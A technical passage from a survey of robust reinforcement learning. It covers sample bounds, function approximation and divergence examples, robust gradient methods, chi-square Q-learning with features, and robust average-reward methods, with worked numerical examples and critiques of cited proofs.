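Up to a factor of two, the right-hand side is $1/\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the range is at most 4.8, compared with up to 100 in the standard problem. When next-state values lie close together, the targets depend less on which next state the learner observes, so they are less noisy. One of the four factors of $H$ in the standard bound therefore becomes $1/\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}$. The bound stays the same if the radius $\sigma$ is below $1-\gamma$. For a larger radius, it falls by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 in this example.

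Robust learning thus need not require more samples than standard learning, at least for total variation and a fixed absolute error. But an error of 0.1 is 2% of a range of 4.8 and only 0.1% of a range of 100. If the error must instead be a fixed percentage of the largest possible range, the same formulas imply that robust learning needs about 20 times as many samples as standard learning at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$. This relative error may well be the more useful measure, since a policy depends on differences between values.

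No algorithm can do arbitrarily well. Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound for total variation with a generative model, and Jiao and Li carry it over to a single trajectory:

$$\frac{H^2}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}.$$

Any method needs at least this many transitions on some problem, up to constants and logarithms. With a generative model, the estimated-kernel method of Shi and colleagues matches the corresponding bound. The main term for redirected next states is larger by a factor of $H$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

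Standard Q-learning has the same gap to its own lower bound, and Li, Cai and colleagues proved that the algorithm cannot avoid it. Jiao and Li conjecture that the gap is also unavoidable for robust Q-learning, but nobody has proved this. Variance reduction closes the gap in the standard case, so a version of it with redirected next states might close the gap in the robust case.

The extra factor comes with lower memory use. Jiao and Li's method stores about a dozen numbers per state-action pair. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores about 120,000 numbers instead of ten million transition probabilities.

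## Large state spaces and function approximation

Even a dozen numbers per state-action pair is too many for most real problems. A robot arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has $10^{12}$ states, and no training run visits more than a sliver of them. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that has few parameters. In the linear case, the designer describes each state by a short list of features $\phi(s)$, such as joint angles or the distance to an obstacle, and the learner adjusts one weight per feature:

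$$V_\theta(s)=\phi(s)^\top\theta.$$

Changing one weight changes the estimated values of many states, so the learner can estimate the values of states it has never visited. But this coupling can also make learning diverge, and robust learning is more prone to this than standard learning.

### Why features endanger convergence

When the learner evaluates a fixed policy, applying the Bellman operator $T$ to $V_\theta$ usually gives values that no choice of weights $\theta$ can reproduce. The projection $\Pi$ replaces them with the closest values that the learner can represent. These minimize the sum of squared differences across states, with each state $s$ weighted by $\xi(s)$, the long-run share of time that the training trajectory spends in $s$. TD learning with features looks for a solution of $V_\theta=\Pi TV_\theta$.

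In the standard problem, the weights $\xi$ and the expected next-state values come from the same kernel $P$. For any list of values $v$, this gives

$$\sum_s\xi(s)\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)v(s')\Big)^2\le\sum_s\xi(s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)v(s')^2=\sum_{s'}\xi(s')v(s')^2.$$

The inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The equality holds because $\xi$ is the long-run distribution of $P$, which another step under $P$ leaves unchanged. $T$ therefore contracts by a factor of $\gamma$ in the $\xi$-weighted norm. The projection never lengthens a vector in that norm, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, so $\Pi T$ contracts too.

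In the robust problem, the weights still come from $P^0$, but the targets use the worst-case kernel. That kernel has a different long-run distribution, so the weights no longer match it. The robust operator still contracts when error is measured by its largest value over all states, but a least-squares projection can increase that largest error.

In an example with two states and one action, every step gives a reward of −1 and $\gamma=0.9$, so both states are worth −10 under any kernel. From either state, the next state is state 1 with probability 0.99 and state 2 with probability 0.01. The learner has a single feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so its value estimates are $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Standard TD learning converges to $\theta=-9.0$, which is nearly right for state 1, where the agent spends 99% of its time.

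Now let nature redirect a share $R=0.2$ of all transitions. For negative $\theta$, state 2 looks like the worst state, and the worst-case expected value is $0.8\times1.01\,\theta+0.2\times2\theta=1.208\,\theta$. One sweep of the projected robust operator then gives

$$\theta\leftarrow1.066\,\theta-0.98.$$

After 100 sweeps, $\theta$ is about −8,900. Each sweep lowers the value of state 1, and the shared weight lowers the value of state 2 by twice as much. Because nature chooses transitions to state 2, this decrease also lowers the next target. Tabular robust learning on the same problem converges to −10 for both states.

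### A limit on how much nature can raise a probability

The earliest convergence proof for robust learning with features comes from Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\hat P$ be the kernel that generates the training trajectory. They assume that for some constant $\alpha<1$, every kernel $p$ in the uncertainty set satisfies

$$\gamma\,p(s'|s)\le\alpha\,\hat P(s'|s)\qquad\text{for all states }s\text{ and }s'.$$

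With this condition, an expectation under the worst kernel is, after discounting, at most $\alpha$ times an expectation under $\hat P$. If $y$ and $z$ are two lists of values, then

$$|Ty(s)-Tz(s)|\le\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,|y(s')-z(s')|\le\alpha\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s)\,|y(s')-z(s')|,$$

where $p$ is the worst kernel for one of the two lists. The right-hand side contains only $\hat P$, so the standard argument applies again, and $\Pi T$ contracts by $\alpha$. Roy and colleagues adopt the condition as their Assumption 4.1.

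Summing the condition over all next states gives $\gamma\le\alpha$, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The condition also limits the ratio $p/\hat P$ to at most $\alpha/\gamma$, which is less than $1/\gamma$. Nature may therefore raise any transition probability by at most 11% at $\gamma=0.9$ and by at most 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. If a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 per step in the simulator, the worst-case probability can be at most 0.111 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.101 at $\gamma=0.99$. Nature also can't give positive probability to a next state that never follows the current one in training. In the two-state example, nature raises the probability of state 2 from 0.01 to 0.208, a factor of about 21.

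Roy and colleagues state the condition for every action, with $\hat P$ as the kernel of an exploration policy, which makes it even stricter. Suppose each of four actions leads with certainty to a different square, and the exploration policy picks each action with probability 1/4. Then $\hat P$ gives each square a probability of 1/4, and the condition fails whenever $\gamma \geq 1/4$. A learner that only evaluates one policy can avoid this by collecting its data with that policy.

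Their Theorem 4.3 covers the proxy set. Its mismatch with the true set now appears in a weighted form, $\beta_\xi$, which is never smaller than the $\beta$ of the tabular theorems and grows when some states are rare. The theorem guarantees a contraction if

$$\alpha^2+\gamma^2\beta_\xi^2<\tfrac12.$$

Since $\alpha$ is at least $\gamma$, this requires $\gamma<1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, even if $\beta_\xi$ is tiny. At $\gamma=0.7$, a reward ten steps away is discounted to less than 3% of its value. If the proxy set equals the true set, $\alpha<1$ is enough.

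The limit of 0.71 comes from a crude step in the proof, which bounds $(a+b)^2$ by $2a^2+2b^2$. Using the triangle inequality instead gives the contraction factor $\alpha+\gamma\beta_\xi$. The operator then contracts whenever this sum is below 1, a condition that holds in every case the theorem covers and in many others. The restriction on how far nature can raise a probability still applies.

Even if the condition holds, the accuracy guarantee is weak when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. If the two sets coincide, the error of the solution in the $\xi$-weighted norm is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error of the best representable approximation. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is at least 100. Roy and colleagues state that the theorem also guarantees convergence for TD(λ) and related methods, but it covers only the one-step operator, and for positive λ the sampled traces define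 a different operator.

Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may seem quite restrictive. They prove that the iteration can diverge if the condition fails at a single state, even when the learner stores that state's value exactly. They also describe two situations in which the condition is less of a limitation. First, it does not apply to transitions to terminal states, so in problems where the only decision is when to stop, a trajectory that never stops can be used for every policy. They used this to price stock options under a model in which the probability of the stock price rising was uncertain. Second, if the features only average values, for instance by sorting states into groups that share one value, the projection cannot increase the largest error, so the robust operator keeps its contraction factor $\gamma$ without any such condition.

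### Robust least squares policy iteration

Standard least squares policy iteration searches for a good policy by repeating two steps. It estimates the Q-function of the current policy from recorded transitions, then switches to the policy that is greedy for this estimate. The projected Bellman equation is linear in the weights, so each evaluation requires solving only one small system of linear equations.

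The minimum over the uncertainty set makes the robust equation nonlinear, so Tamar and colleagues add an inner loop. They compute the reward plus the discounted worst-case value under the current weights for every recorded transition, fit new weights to these targets by least squares, and repeat both steps until the weights stop changing. The matrix in the least squares formula depends only on the features, so they invert it only once. Their method assumes that the uncertainty set is known.

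Panaganti and Kalathil's robust least squares policy iteration (2021) drops this assumption by using the proxy set of Roy and colleagues, and so inherits that set's drawbacks. As shown in the discussion of TD(λ), the method's contraction condition can hold only for discount factors below 1/2.

### Gradient methods

Another approach gives up on contraction. It defines an error that is zero when the projected robust equation holds, and moves the weights downhill. Roy and colleagues call this error the *mean squared robust projected Bellman error*:

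$$J(\theta)=\|V_\theta-\Pi\hat TV_\theta\|_\xi^2=\mathbb E[\tilde d\phi]^\top\,\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\tilde d\phi],$$

where $\hat T$ is the robust operator with the proxy set and $\tilde d$ is the robust temporal difference from TD(λ), now computed with $V_\theta$.

The gradient of $J$ is a product of expectations, and two of the factors depend on the random next state. Estimating both from the same transition gives a biased product. Drawing a second, independent next state would remove the bias, but a single trajectory doesn't offer one. The learner therefore keeps a second weight vector $w$, which estimates $\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb E[\tilde d\phi]$ on a faster time scale:

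$$w\leftarrow w+b_t\,(\tilde d-\phi^\top w)\,\phi.$$

Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the gradient of $-\hat\rho(V_\theta)$, and $\phi'$ the features of the next state. The main weights follow one of two slower updates, robust versions of the standard methods GTD2 and TDC:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+a_t\,\big(\phi-\gamma\phi'-\gamma\mu(\theta)\big)\,(\phi^\top w)\qquad\text{(robust-GTD2)},$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+a_t\,\big[\tilde d\,\phi-\gamma\,(\phi'+\mu(\theta))\,(\phi^\top w)\big]\qquad\text{(robust-TDC)}.$$

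Roy and colleagues extend both to smooth nonlinear formulas such as neural networks, adding a term for the curvature of $V_\theta$ and a projection that keeps the weights bounded. Under their Theorem 4.6, the weights converge with probability 1 to the set of stable resting points of gradient descent on $J$, provided that the step sizes satisfy the usual sum conditions and $a_t/b_t$ tends to zero.

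The proof has a gap. It needs $\mu$ to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the weights changes $\mu$ by at most a proportional amount. Here $\mu(\theta)=\Phi_\theta^\top x^*(\theta)$, where the rows of $\Phi_\theta$ are the gradients of the state values and $x^*(\theta)$ is the worst error in the proxy set. To compare two weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the proof replaces $x^*(\theta')$ with $x^*(\theta)$ without justification. With linear features, $\Phi_\theta$ does not depend on the weights, so the difference after the replacement is exactly zero, and the penalty would have the same gradient everywhere.

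This is false for a ball. Suppose there are two states and one feature, with values 1 and −1. The state values are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, the penalty is $\kappa\sqrt2\,|\theta|$, and its slope jumps from $-\kappa\sqrt2$ to $\kappa\sqrt2$ at $\theta=0$. In general, the gradient of the ball's penalty jumps wherever all states have the same value, and is smooth elsewhere. Adding a small constant under the square root, as Wang and Zhang do in their approximate KL method, would remove the jump. The penalty for an ℓ1 region is worse, since its gradient jumps whenever a different state becomes the best or the worst.

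The penalty is also hard to compute, because for a ball it depends on the values of all states. The learner can reduce it to a quadratic form in the weights, but the matrix of that form is still a sum over all states. Roy and colleagues suggest a low-rank approximation for large problems.

### Smoothing the worst state

Wang and Zou give a gradient method for the contamination set. The minimum over states has a kink wherever the identity of the worst state changes, so they replace it with a smooth function. In terms of rewards, it is

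$$m_\varrho(V)=-\frac1\varrho\log\sum_se^{-\varrho V(s)}.$$

For states worth 10, 5, 1 and 0, this gives −0.32 at $\varrho=1$ and almost exactly 0 at $\varrho=10$. The smoothed operator's solution differs from the true robust value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log S}{\varrho}.$$

With 16 states, $\gamma=0.9$, $R=0.2$ and $\varrho=10$, the limit is 0.5. A larger $\varrho$ lowers the limit but makes the gradient change more abruptly. Each step also requires a sum over all states, which is impractical for the large problems that features are meant to handle.

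Like their Q-learning, their robust TDC needs no condition on $\gamma$. For a run of $T$ steps with both step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen step is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, the same order as for standard TDC with nonlinear function approximation. Increasing $T$ from a million to a hundred million reduces the bound by a factor of 7.5.

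A small gradient doesn't guarantee good values, because $J$ is not convex. In the two-state example, the projected robust equation has no solution. The error $J$ is smallest at $\theta=0$, so gradient descent gives both states a value of 0, although each is worth −10. Smoothing moves this minimum only slightly. Tamar and colleagues avoided such methods for a similar reason, because they could say little about the solutions when the projected operator doesn't contract.

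Wang and Zou compared robust and standard TDC on the 4×4 Frozen Lake grid, with five random features and $\gamma=0.9$. They trained on samples from a perturbed grid, in which the next state was uniformly random with probability $p$, and measured the gradient of $J$ on the unperturbed grid over 30 runs. The gradient shrank faster and varied less with the robust method, while standard TDC could diverge when the mismatch was large. This divergence is surprising because standard TDC has a convergence guarantee for linear features on the process that generates its samples. The fixed step sizes of 0.1 and 0.5 are a likely cause. The experiment also measures progress on the robust error, which standard TDC isn't designed to minimise.

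In many cases neither gradient method is necessary. Suppose the features can represent a constant, the data come from the policy under evaluation, and $R$ is the same everywhere. Let $W$ be the values that standard TD learning finds with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. The projection leaves constants unchanged, so the calculation for tables carries over, and

$$V=W+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\min_sW(s)$$

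is the only solution of the projected robust equation without smoothing. With one ℓ2 ball for all pairs, the solution is the standard TD solution minus $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its penalty. The learner then has to compute the minimum or the penalty only once, at the end. The two-state example diverges only because its single feature can't represent a constant. Gradient methods are still useful when the radius varies between state-action pairs or the data come from another policy.

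### Chi-square Q-learning with features

The methods above evaluate a given policy or need strict conditions to improve one. In a paper first posted in October 2025, Mandal and colleagues learn the optimal robust Q-function for a chi-square set from a single trajectory, with linear features and for every $\gamma$ below 1. They treat the worst-case target and the projection separately.

With their identity for the square root, the chi-square dual becomes

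$$\min_qq\cdot V=\max_{\eta,\;u>0}\Big\{\eta-\frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma}}2\Big(\frac{\mathbb E[\eta-V(s')]_+^2}u+u\Big)\Big\}.$$

The best scale $u$ equals the square root. For action B at a radius of 0.2, $\eta$ is still 15.56 and $u$ is 11.02. With these values, the estimates from single next states average 3.49, which is the exact worst case.

Let $x=[\eta-V(s')]_+$ for the observed next state. The learner moves $\eta$ in proportion to $1-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,x/u$, and $u$ in proportion to $x^2/u^2-1$. Both directions are unbiased, and the objective is jointly concave in $\eta$ and $u$, so the learner can update them at the same speed. The three-time-scale method of Liang and colleagues works with the square root directly, and its objective has a kink where $\eta$ equals the lowest next-state value. For action B, the slope drops there from 1 to 0.23. Mandal and colleagues point out that the earlier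 convergence proof assumes a smoothness that such kinks can violate.

When an action's outcome is certain, the best $u$ is zero, and the algorithm cannot divide by it. So it keeps $u$ above a floor $\ell$, which lowers the worst-case value by at most $\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\ell/2$. For action A, whose exact worst-case value is 5, a floor of 0.1 gives 4.99.

With many states, the learner can't store $\eta$ and $u$ for every pair either. Both get their own features and weights, with a parameterisation that keeps $u$ above its floor. Training then proceeds in blocks:

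1. The learner clips the current Q-function to the range from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which contains all possible values for rewards between −1 and 1, and freezes it.
2. Over the next $N$ transitions, it learns the weights for $\eta$ and $u$ with the frozen values as $V$, and averages them.
3. Over another $K$ transitions, it computes robust targets from the frozen values and the averaged weights, and fits the Q-function's weights to them by regression.
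4. The new Q-function becomes the frozen one for the next block, and the trajectory continues without a reset.

Inside a block the targets don't depend on the weights that the learner is fitting, so the regression is an ordinary one and needs no contraction. From one block to the next, the Q-function undergoes one exact robust backup plus an error. The exact backup shrinks the distance to $Q^*_{\mathcal P}$ by $\gamma$, and the errors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest. After $m$ blocks, the expected largest error is at most

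$$\gamma^m\|\hat Q_0-Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big\{\varepsilon_K+\frac\gamma{\mu_\phi}\Big[\varepsilon_N+\varepsilon_{\eta,u}+\frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma}}2\,\ell\Big]+\mathcal E_Q\Big\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_K$ and $\varepsilon_N$ are sampling errors that go to zero as the blocks get longer, and $\varepsilon_{\eta,u}$ is the error from representing $\eta$ and $u$ by features. $\mu_\phi$ measures how well the trajectory covers the directions in feature space. In the tabular case, it is essentially the share of visits that go to the least-visited state-action pair.

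The last term contains the effect of the projection. $\mathcal E_Q$ is the largest error that the features cause when the learner fits the robust backup of any Q-function in its class. It can be large even if the features represent $Q^*_{\mathcal P}$ perfectly. The theorem thus replaces a condition on $\gamma$ with an error term that may be too large for the bound to be useful.

In the two-state example, the method works well but its error bound is loose. Frozen targets alone wouldn't help, because with exact regression they reproduce the diverging sweeps. When values are clipped to the range from −10 to 10, the same sweeps, still with the contamination target, converge to −9.4 for state 1 and −10 for state 2, where clipping stops the decrease. The true values are both −10, so the error is about 0.6. But $\mathcal E_Q$ is 4.9, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives an error bound of 49, even though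 two clipped values can differ by at most 20.

If the features are good enough for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, a trajectory length of order $1/\varepsilon^6$ is enough, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the best tabular methods. Halving the error therefore multiplies this bound by 64. Most of the gap comes from the floor, whose bias is proportional to $\ell$, so $\ell$ has to shrink with $\varepsilon$. The gradients for $u$ grow as $1/\ell^2$, and averaging out their noise takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ transitions per block, while the regression needs only $1/\varepsilon^4$.

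### The cliff and the pendulum

Mandal and colleagues first tested the algorithm with one feature per state-action pair, which amounts to a table, on a small grid with a cliff between start and goal. In training, each move failed with probability 0.1, sending the agent in one of the other directions. The chi-square radius of 0.1 covers failure probabilities up to 0.195. After six million transitions, the robust policy stayed further from the cliff than the standard one. It did worse than the standard policy when the failure probability was near its training value, but better towards the upper end of the covered range. Floors of 0.1 and 0.3 gave smaller errors than a floor of 1.

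Their second experiment replaces the linear features with neural networks. The task is to swing up and balance a pendulum using three possible torques. In training, a nonzero torque is reversed with probability 0.1, and the radius of 0.25 covers reversal probabilities up to 0.25. Each run began with 150,000 steps of Double DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks. It then split into a standard branch and two robust branches, which all started from the same network and stored data. One robust branch computed $\eta$ and $u$ linearly from the Q-network's internal features, and the other used separate networks for them.

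Thirty blocks followed, each with 3,000 new transitions and 1,000 updates of the Q-network. The robust branches also made 5,000 updates of $\eta$ and $u$ per block. At reversal probabilities of 0 and 0.05, the branches performed almost equally well. At 0.25, the robust branches earned 129 and 125 more points per episode than the standard one, with 95% confidence intervals of 95 to 164 and 86 to 165 over ten runs. The linear version did about as well as the one with separate networks.

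The test suits a chi-square set because it changes only the frequency of a fault that already occurs in training. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, since the features change during training and the learner reuses stored transitions.

### Recorded data and structured models

Other methods obtain guarantees by assuming more about the data or the environment. Fitted methods learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, alternating between computing robust targets for the whole set and fitting a function to those targets, much like the blocks above. The data must cover the relevant states well enough, because the worst-case kernel may lead the agent to states that are rare under $P^0$. Other methods assume that the transition probabilities are themselves linear in known features, which lets them infer unseen transitions from observed ones.

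Mandal and colleagues also discuss a 2023 actor-critic method by Zhou and colleagues, which adapts the uncertainty set to the features so that nominal samples give unbiased targets. The method's sufficient condition for a projected contraction limits the set's radius to a multiple of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, the same factor that limits the ℓ2 ball in robust Q-learning.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) lets the learner collect its own data by exploring. The learner fits the dual variable as a function of the state-action pair by minimising an average loss over the observed transitions, then uses the result in the robust backup. The analysis assumes that the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, a measure of the problem's complexity, is small, but it doesn't require linear features.

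## Worst-case average reward

Most of the methods so far discount future rewards, but many systems run for years without a natural discount factor. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) lists queues, inventories, automatic guided vehicles and communication networks as examples. Operators of such systems usually care about the average reward per step.

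Discounting can make an agent reject a decision that is better in the long run. Suppose a factory earns 0.5 per step, and an overhaul would stop production for 200 steps and raise earnings to 0.6 per step from then on. The overhaul earns more in the long run. But at $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted value is about 8, compared with 50 for carrying on as before. A discounted agent chooses the overhaul only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.9991.

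The robust average reward of a policy is

$$g^\pi_{\mathcal P}=\min_{P_0,P_1,\ldots\,\in\,\mathcal P}\ \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

As in the discounted problem, a fixed kernel can lower a stationary policy's average reward as much as kernels that change over time. Rewards over any finite number of steps don't affect the long-run average, so a reward of 100 at the first step and nothing afterwards gives the same average as no reward at all.

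### The robust average-reward equation

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation now has two unknowns, the number $g$ and a list of *relative values* $V$:

$$g+V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}q\cdot V\Big].$$

For the best policy it becomes

$$g+Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\max_bQ(s',b).$$

If a pair $(g,Q)$ solves the second equation, $g$ is the best achievable robust average reward, and the greedy policy for $Q$ achieves it.

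For the machine from the robust TD example, a total variation radius of 0.05 again gives a worst case with a breakdown probability of 0.15 and a recovery probability of 0.45. The machine then works in 75% of steps and earns 1 in each, so $g=0.75$, compared with 0.83 under the nominal kernel. The relative values of the two states differ by 1.67, which is how much more the agent collects in total if the machine starts working rather than broken.

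The equation determines only this difference, because adding a constant to $V$ changes both sides equally. The usual convergence proof fails for the same reason. If two tables differ by 1 in every entry, they still do after the backup, so the operator is not a contraction in any norm.

In *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues show that every solution $V$ is, up to a constant, the relative value function of some worst-case kernel. But the relative value function of a worst-case kernel is not always a solution. Suppose a start state leads with probability $p$ to a state that gives a reward of 1 once and then leads to a final state with no reward. Otherwise, the start state leads straight to the final state. If $p$ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the average reward is zero for every $p$, so every kernel is a worst case, but only $p=0.4$ gives relative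 values that solve the equation.

Wang and colleagues also allow for solutions that differ by more than a constant. Their own assumptions rule this out. They assume that every kernel in the set gives a *unichain*, a process with only one group of states that it can enter and never leave. Suppose $V_1$ and $V_2$ both solve the equation, with worst-case kernels $P_1$ and $P_2$ under the policy, and let $D=V_1-V_2$. The inequality from the discounted contraction proof gives

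$$P_1D\le D\le P_2D.$$

Under $P_1$, states where $D$ is smallest can therefore lead only to one another, and the same holds under $P_2$ for states where $D$ is largest. If $D$ weren't constant, these two groups would be separate, and by rectangularity the uncertainty set would contain a kernel that equals $P_1$ on the first group and $P_2$ on the second. Under that kernel, the process could never leave either group after entering it, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for the optimal equation if the assumption covers all policies.

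The assumption is restrictive. The factory violates it because, under a policy that never overhauls the plant, the old plant and the overhauled plant are two such groups.

### The limit of the discounted problem

For a single kernel, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value tends to the average reward as $\gamma$ goes to 1. This may not hold for the worst case over infinitely many kernels. Suppose an agent gets no reward until it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the probability of reaching that state at each step can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Every kernel then has an average reward of 1, but at any fixed $\gamma$ some kernels have a discounted value arbitrarily close to zero.

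Wang and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming unichains and closed uncertainty sets. They then prove that the convergence is uniform over all policies and kernels, so that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,V^\pi_{\mathcal P,\gamma}(s)=g^\pi_{\mathcal P}.$$

The scaled values in the machine's two states are 0.789 and 0.633 at $\gamma=0.9$, and 0.754 and 0.738 at $\gamma=0.99$. In general, scaled values differ from $g$ by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the *span* of the relative values, which is their maximum minus their minimum.

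Therefore, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, any deterministic policy that is optimal for the robust discounted problem also has the best robust average reward. The number of deterministic policies is finite, so there is a gap between the best average and the next best. Once every scaled value is less than half this gap from its limit, a policy with a worse average can't be optimal for the discounted problem. The required $\gamma$ depends on the gap, which the designer doesn't know.

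Wang and colleagues therefore raise the discount factor during planning, using $\gamma_t=(t+1)/(t+2)$ in sweep $t$. This is equivalent to undiscounted value iteration, because their table multiplied by $t+1$ is exactly the worst-case total reward over $t$ steps. The table's error therefore falls only as $1/t$.

### Robust relative value iteration from samples

Undiscounted backups increase the table's values by about $g$ per sweep. *Relative value iteration* keeps them bounded by subtracting a reference value each time. Wang and colleagues' sample-based version evaluates a fixed policy as follows.

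1. The learner starts from any list of values $V_0$.
2. In round $n$, it requests next states from the generative model for every state and action, and computes an estimate $\hat\sigma_{s,a}(V_n)$ of the worst case $\min_q q\cdot V_n$.
3. It averages over the policy's actions to get $\hat TV_n(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)[r(s,a)+\hat\sigma_{s,a}(V_n)]$.
4. It subtracts the reference value $f(V_n)$ and moves every entry part of the way:

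$$V_{n+1}(s)=V_n(s)+\eta_n\big[\hat TV_n(s)-f(V_n)-V_n(s)\big].$$

The function $f$ can be the value of one chosen state or the plain average of all values. It must not change too abruptly, must rise by a constant when that constant is added to all values, and must scale by the same number as the values when they are all multiplied by it. When the updates converge, $V=TV-f(V)$, so $f(V)$ equals the robust average reward. If $f$ is the value of the broken state, the machine's values converge to 2.42 for "working" and 0.75 for "broken", so $g$ is 0.75.

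Robust relative value iteration Q-learning replaces the average over the policy's actions with the best next action:

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a)=Q_n(s,a)+\eta_n\big[r(s,a)+\hat\sigma_{s,a}(V_n)-f(Q_n)-Q_n(s,a)\big],\qquad V_n(s)=\max_bQ_n(s,b).$$

The estimate of the worst case depends on the uncertainty set. For contamination, it is again $(1-R)V(s')+R\min V$. The printed formula also multiplies the first term by $\gamma$, but an undiscounted problem has no discount factor. For total variation, chi-square, KL and Wasserstein sets, the learner uses the set's dual formula in the multilevel Monte Carlo estimate from robust discounted Q-learning.

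Wang and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability 1, but their theorems give no convergence rate. The proofs assume unichains, the usual two conditions on the step sizes, and an unbiased estimate whose variance grows at most with the square of the largest table entry. As the step sizes shrink, the noise averages out and the table follows a smooth path given by $dV/dt=TV-f(V)-V$. This path converges to a solution because the operator never increases the largest difference between two tables and $f$ keeps the table from drifting by a constant. The limit is unique, since solutions differ only by a constant and $f(V)=g$ fixes that constant. Their theorem does not state this uniqueness and allows the limit to depend on the initial table.

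For the contamination set, a simpler method exists. Let $Q'$ be the ordinary optimal Q-function under $P^0$ with discount factor $1-R$, and $V'$ its state values. Substituting $Q'$ into the robust average-reward equation shows that it is a solution, with

$$g=R\,\min_sV'(s).$$

Standard discounted Q-learning with $\gamma=1-R$ therefore finds the robust policy, and the lowest state value gives that policy's average reward. For the machine with $R=0.05$, the lowest value is 15.3 and $g$ is 0.766. None of this requires a unichain assumption.

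### A semi-norm in which the operator contracts

Proving a convergence rate requires a measure of error that shrinks with every backup. The span is a natural candidate because it ignores constants, which don't matter here. It is a *semi-norm*, meaning it behaves like a norm but can be zero for a nonzero vector, in this case any nonzero constant vector. The span works well for the machine because each backup multiplies an error in the difference between the two values by 0.4. Convergence proofs for noisy updates carry over from norms to semi-norms with few changes, according to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026).

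However, one backup does not always reduce the span. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. An error of $(0,0,1)$ becomes $(0,1,0)$, then $(1,0,0.5)$, then $(0,0.5,0.5)$. The span stays at 1 for the first two backups and falls to 0.5 at the third. A 2025 version of *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* claims that the span contracts in one step whenever the process can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period. This example refutes the claim because it satisfies both conditions.

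Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, build a semi-norm that takes later backups into account. A simplified version for a single kernel $P$ shows the idea. Pick a factor $\alpha<1$ and define

$$N(v)=\max_{k\ge0}\ \alpha^{-k}\,\mathrm{span}(P^kv).$$

$N$ is large for errors that take a long time to shrink. One backup removes one factor of $1/\alpha$, so $N(Pv)\le\alpha N(v)$. With $\alpha=0.8$, the three-state error has $N=1.56$ at the start, 1.25 after one backup and 1 after two, although its span hasn't changed.

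In the robust problem, the transition kernel and the greedy policy can both change at every step, so Xu and colleagues take the maximum over all sequences of policies and kernels. This maximum is finite only if every such sequence mixes. They assume that under any sequence of deterministic policies, and from any starting state, the nominal process draws its state from one fixed distribution with probability at least $\varepsilon_L$ within some number $L$ of steps. A small chance of a random reset is enough to satisfy this assumption. They also assume that under every deterministic policy, the process can reach all states and has no fixed period.

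Nature must not be able to destroy this overlap. Under contamination, it can't do so for any $R<1$. For total variation, the radius must be below both $\varepsilon_L/(2L)$ and a second limit that depends on the smallest probability of getting from one state to another. If the overlap comes only from a reset with probability 0.01 per step, the radius must be below 0.005. For Wasserstein sets, both limits are multiplied by the smallest distance between two states. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the machine's radius of 0.05 lies exactly on the excluded boundary, but its error still shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per backup.

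*Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) uses a similar construction for the standard, non-robust problem, so the difficulty comes from the missing discount factor rather than robustness.

### Sample bounds for Q-learning and actor-critic methods

Using this semi-norm, Xu and colleagues prove a convergence rate for a close variant of the 2023 algorithm. In each round, the variant updates all state-action pairs and then subtracts the entry of one fixed pair from every entry in the table. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$, the root mean square of the largest error falls below $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $M/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, up to logarithmic factors, where $M$ is the number of state-action pairs. This bound omits a constant that depends on the contraction factor and can be very large if the process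 mixes slowly.

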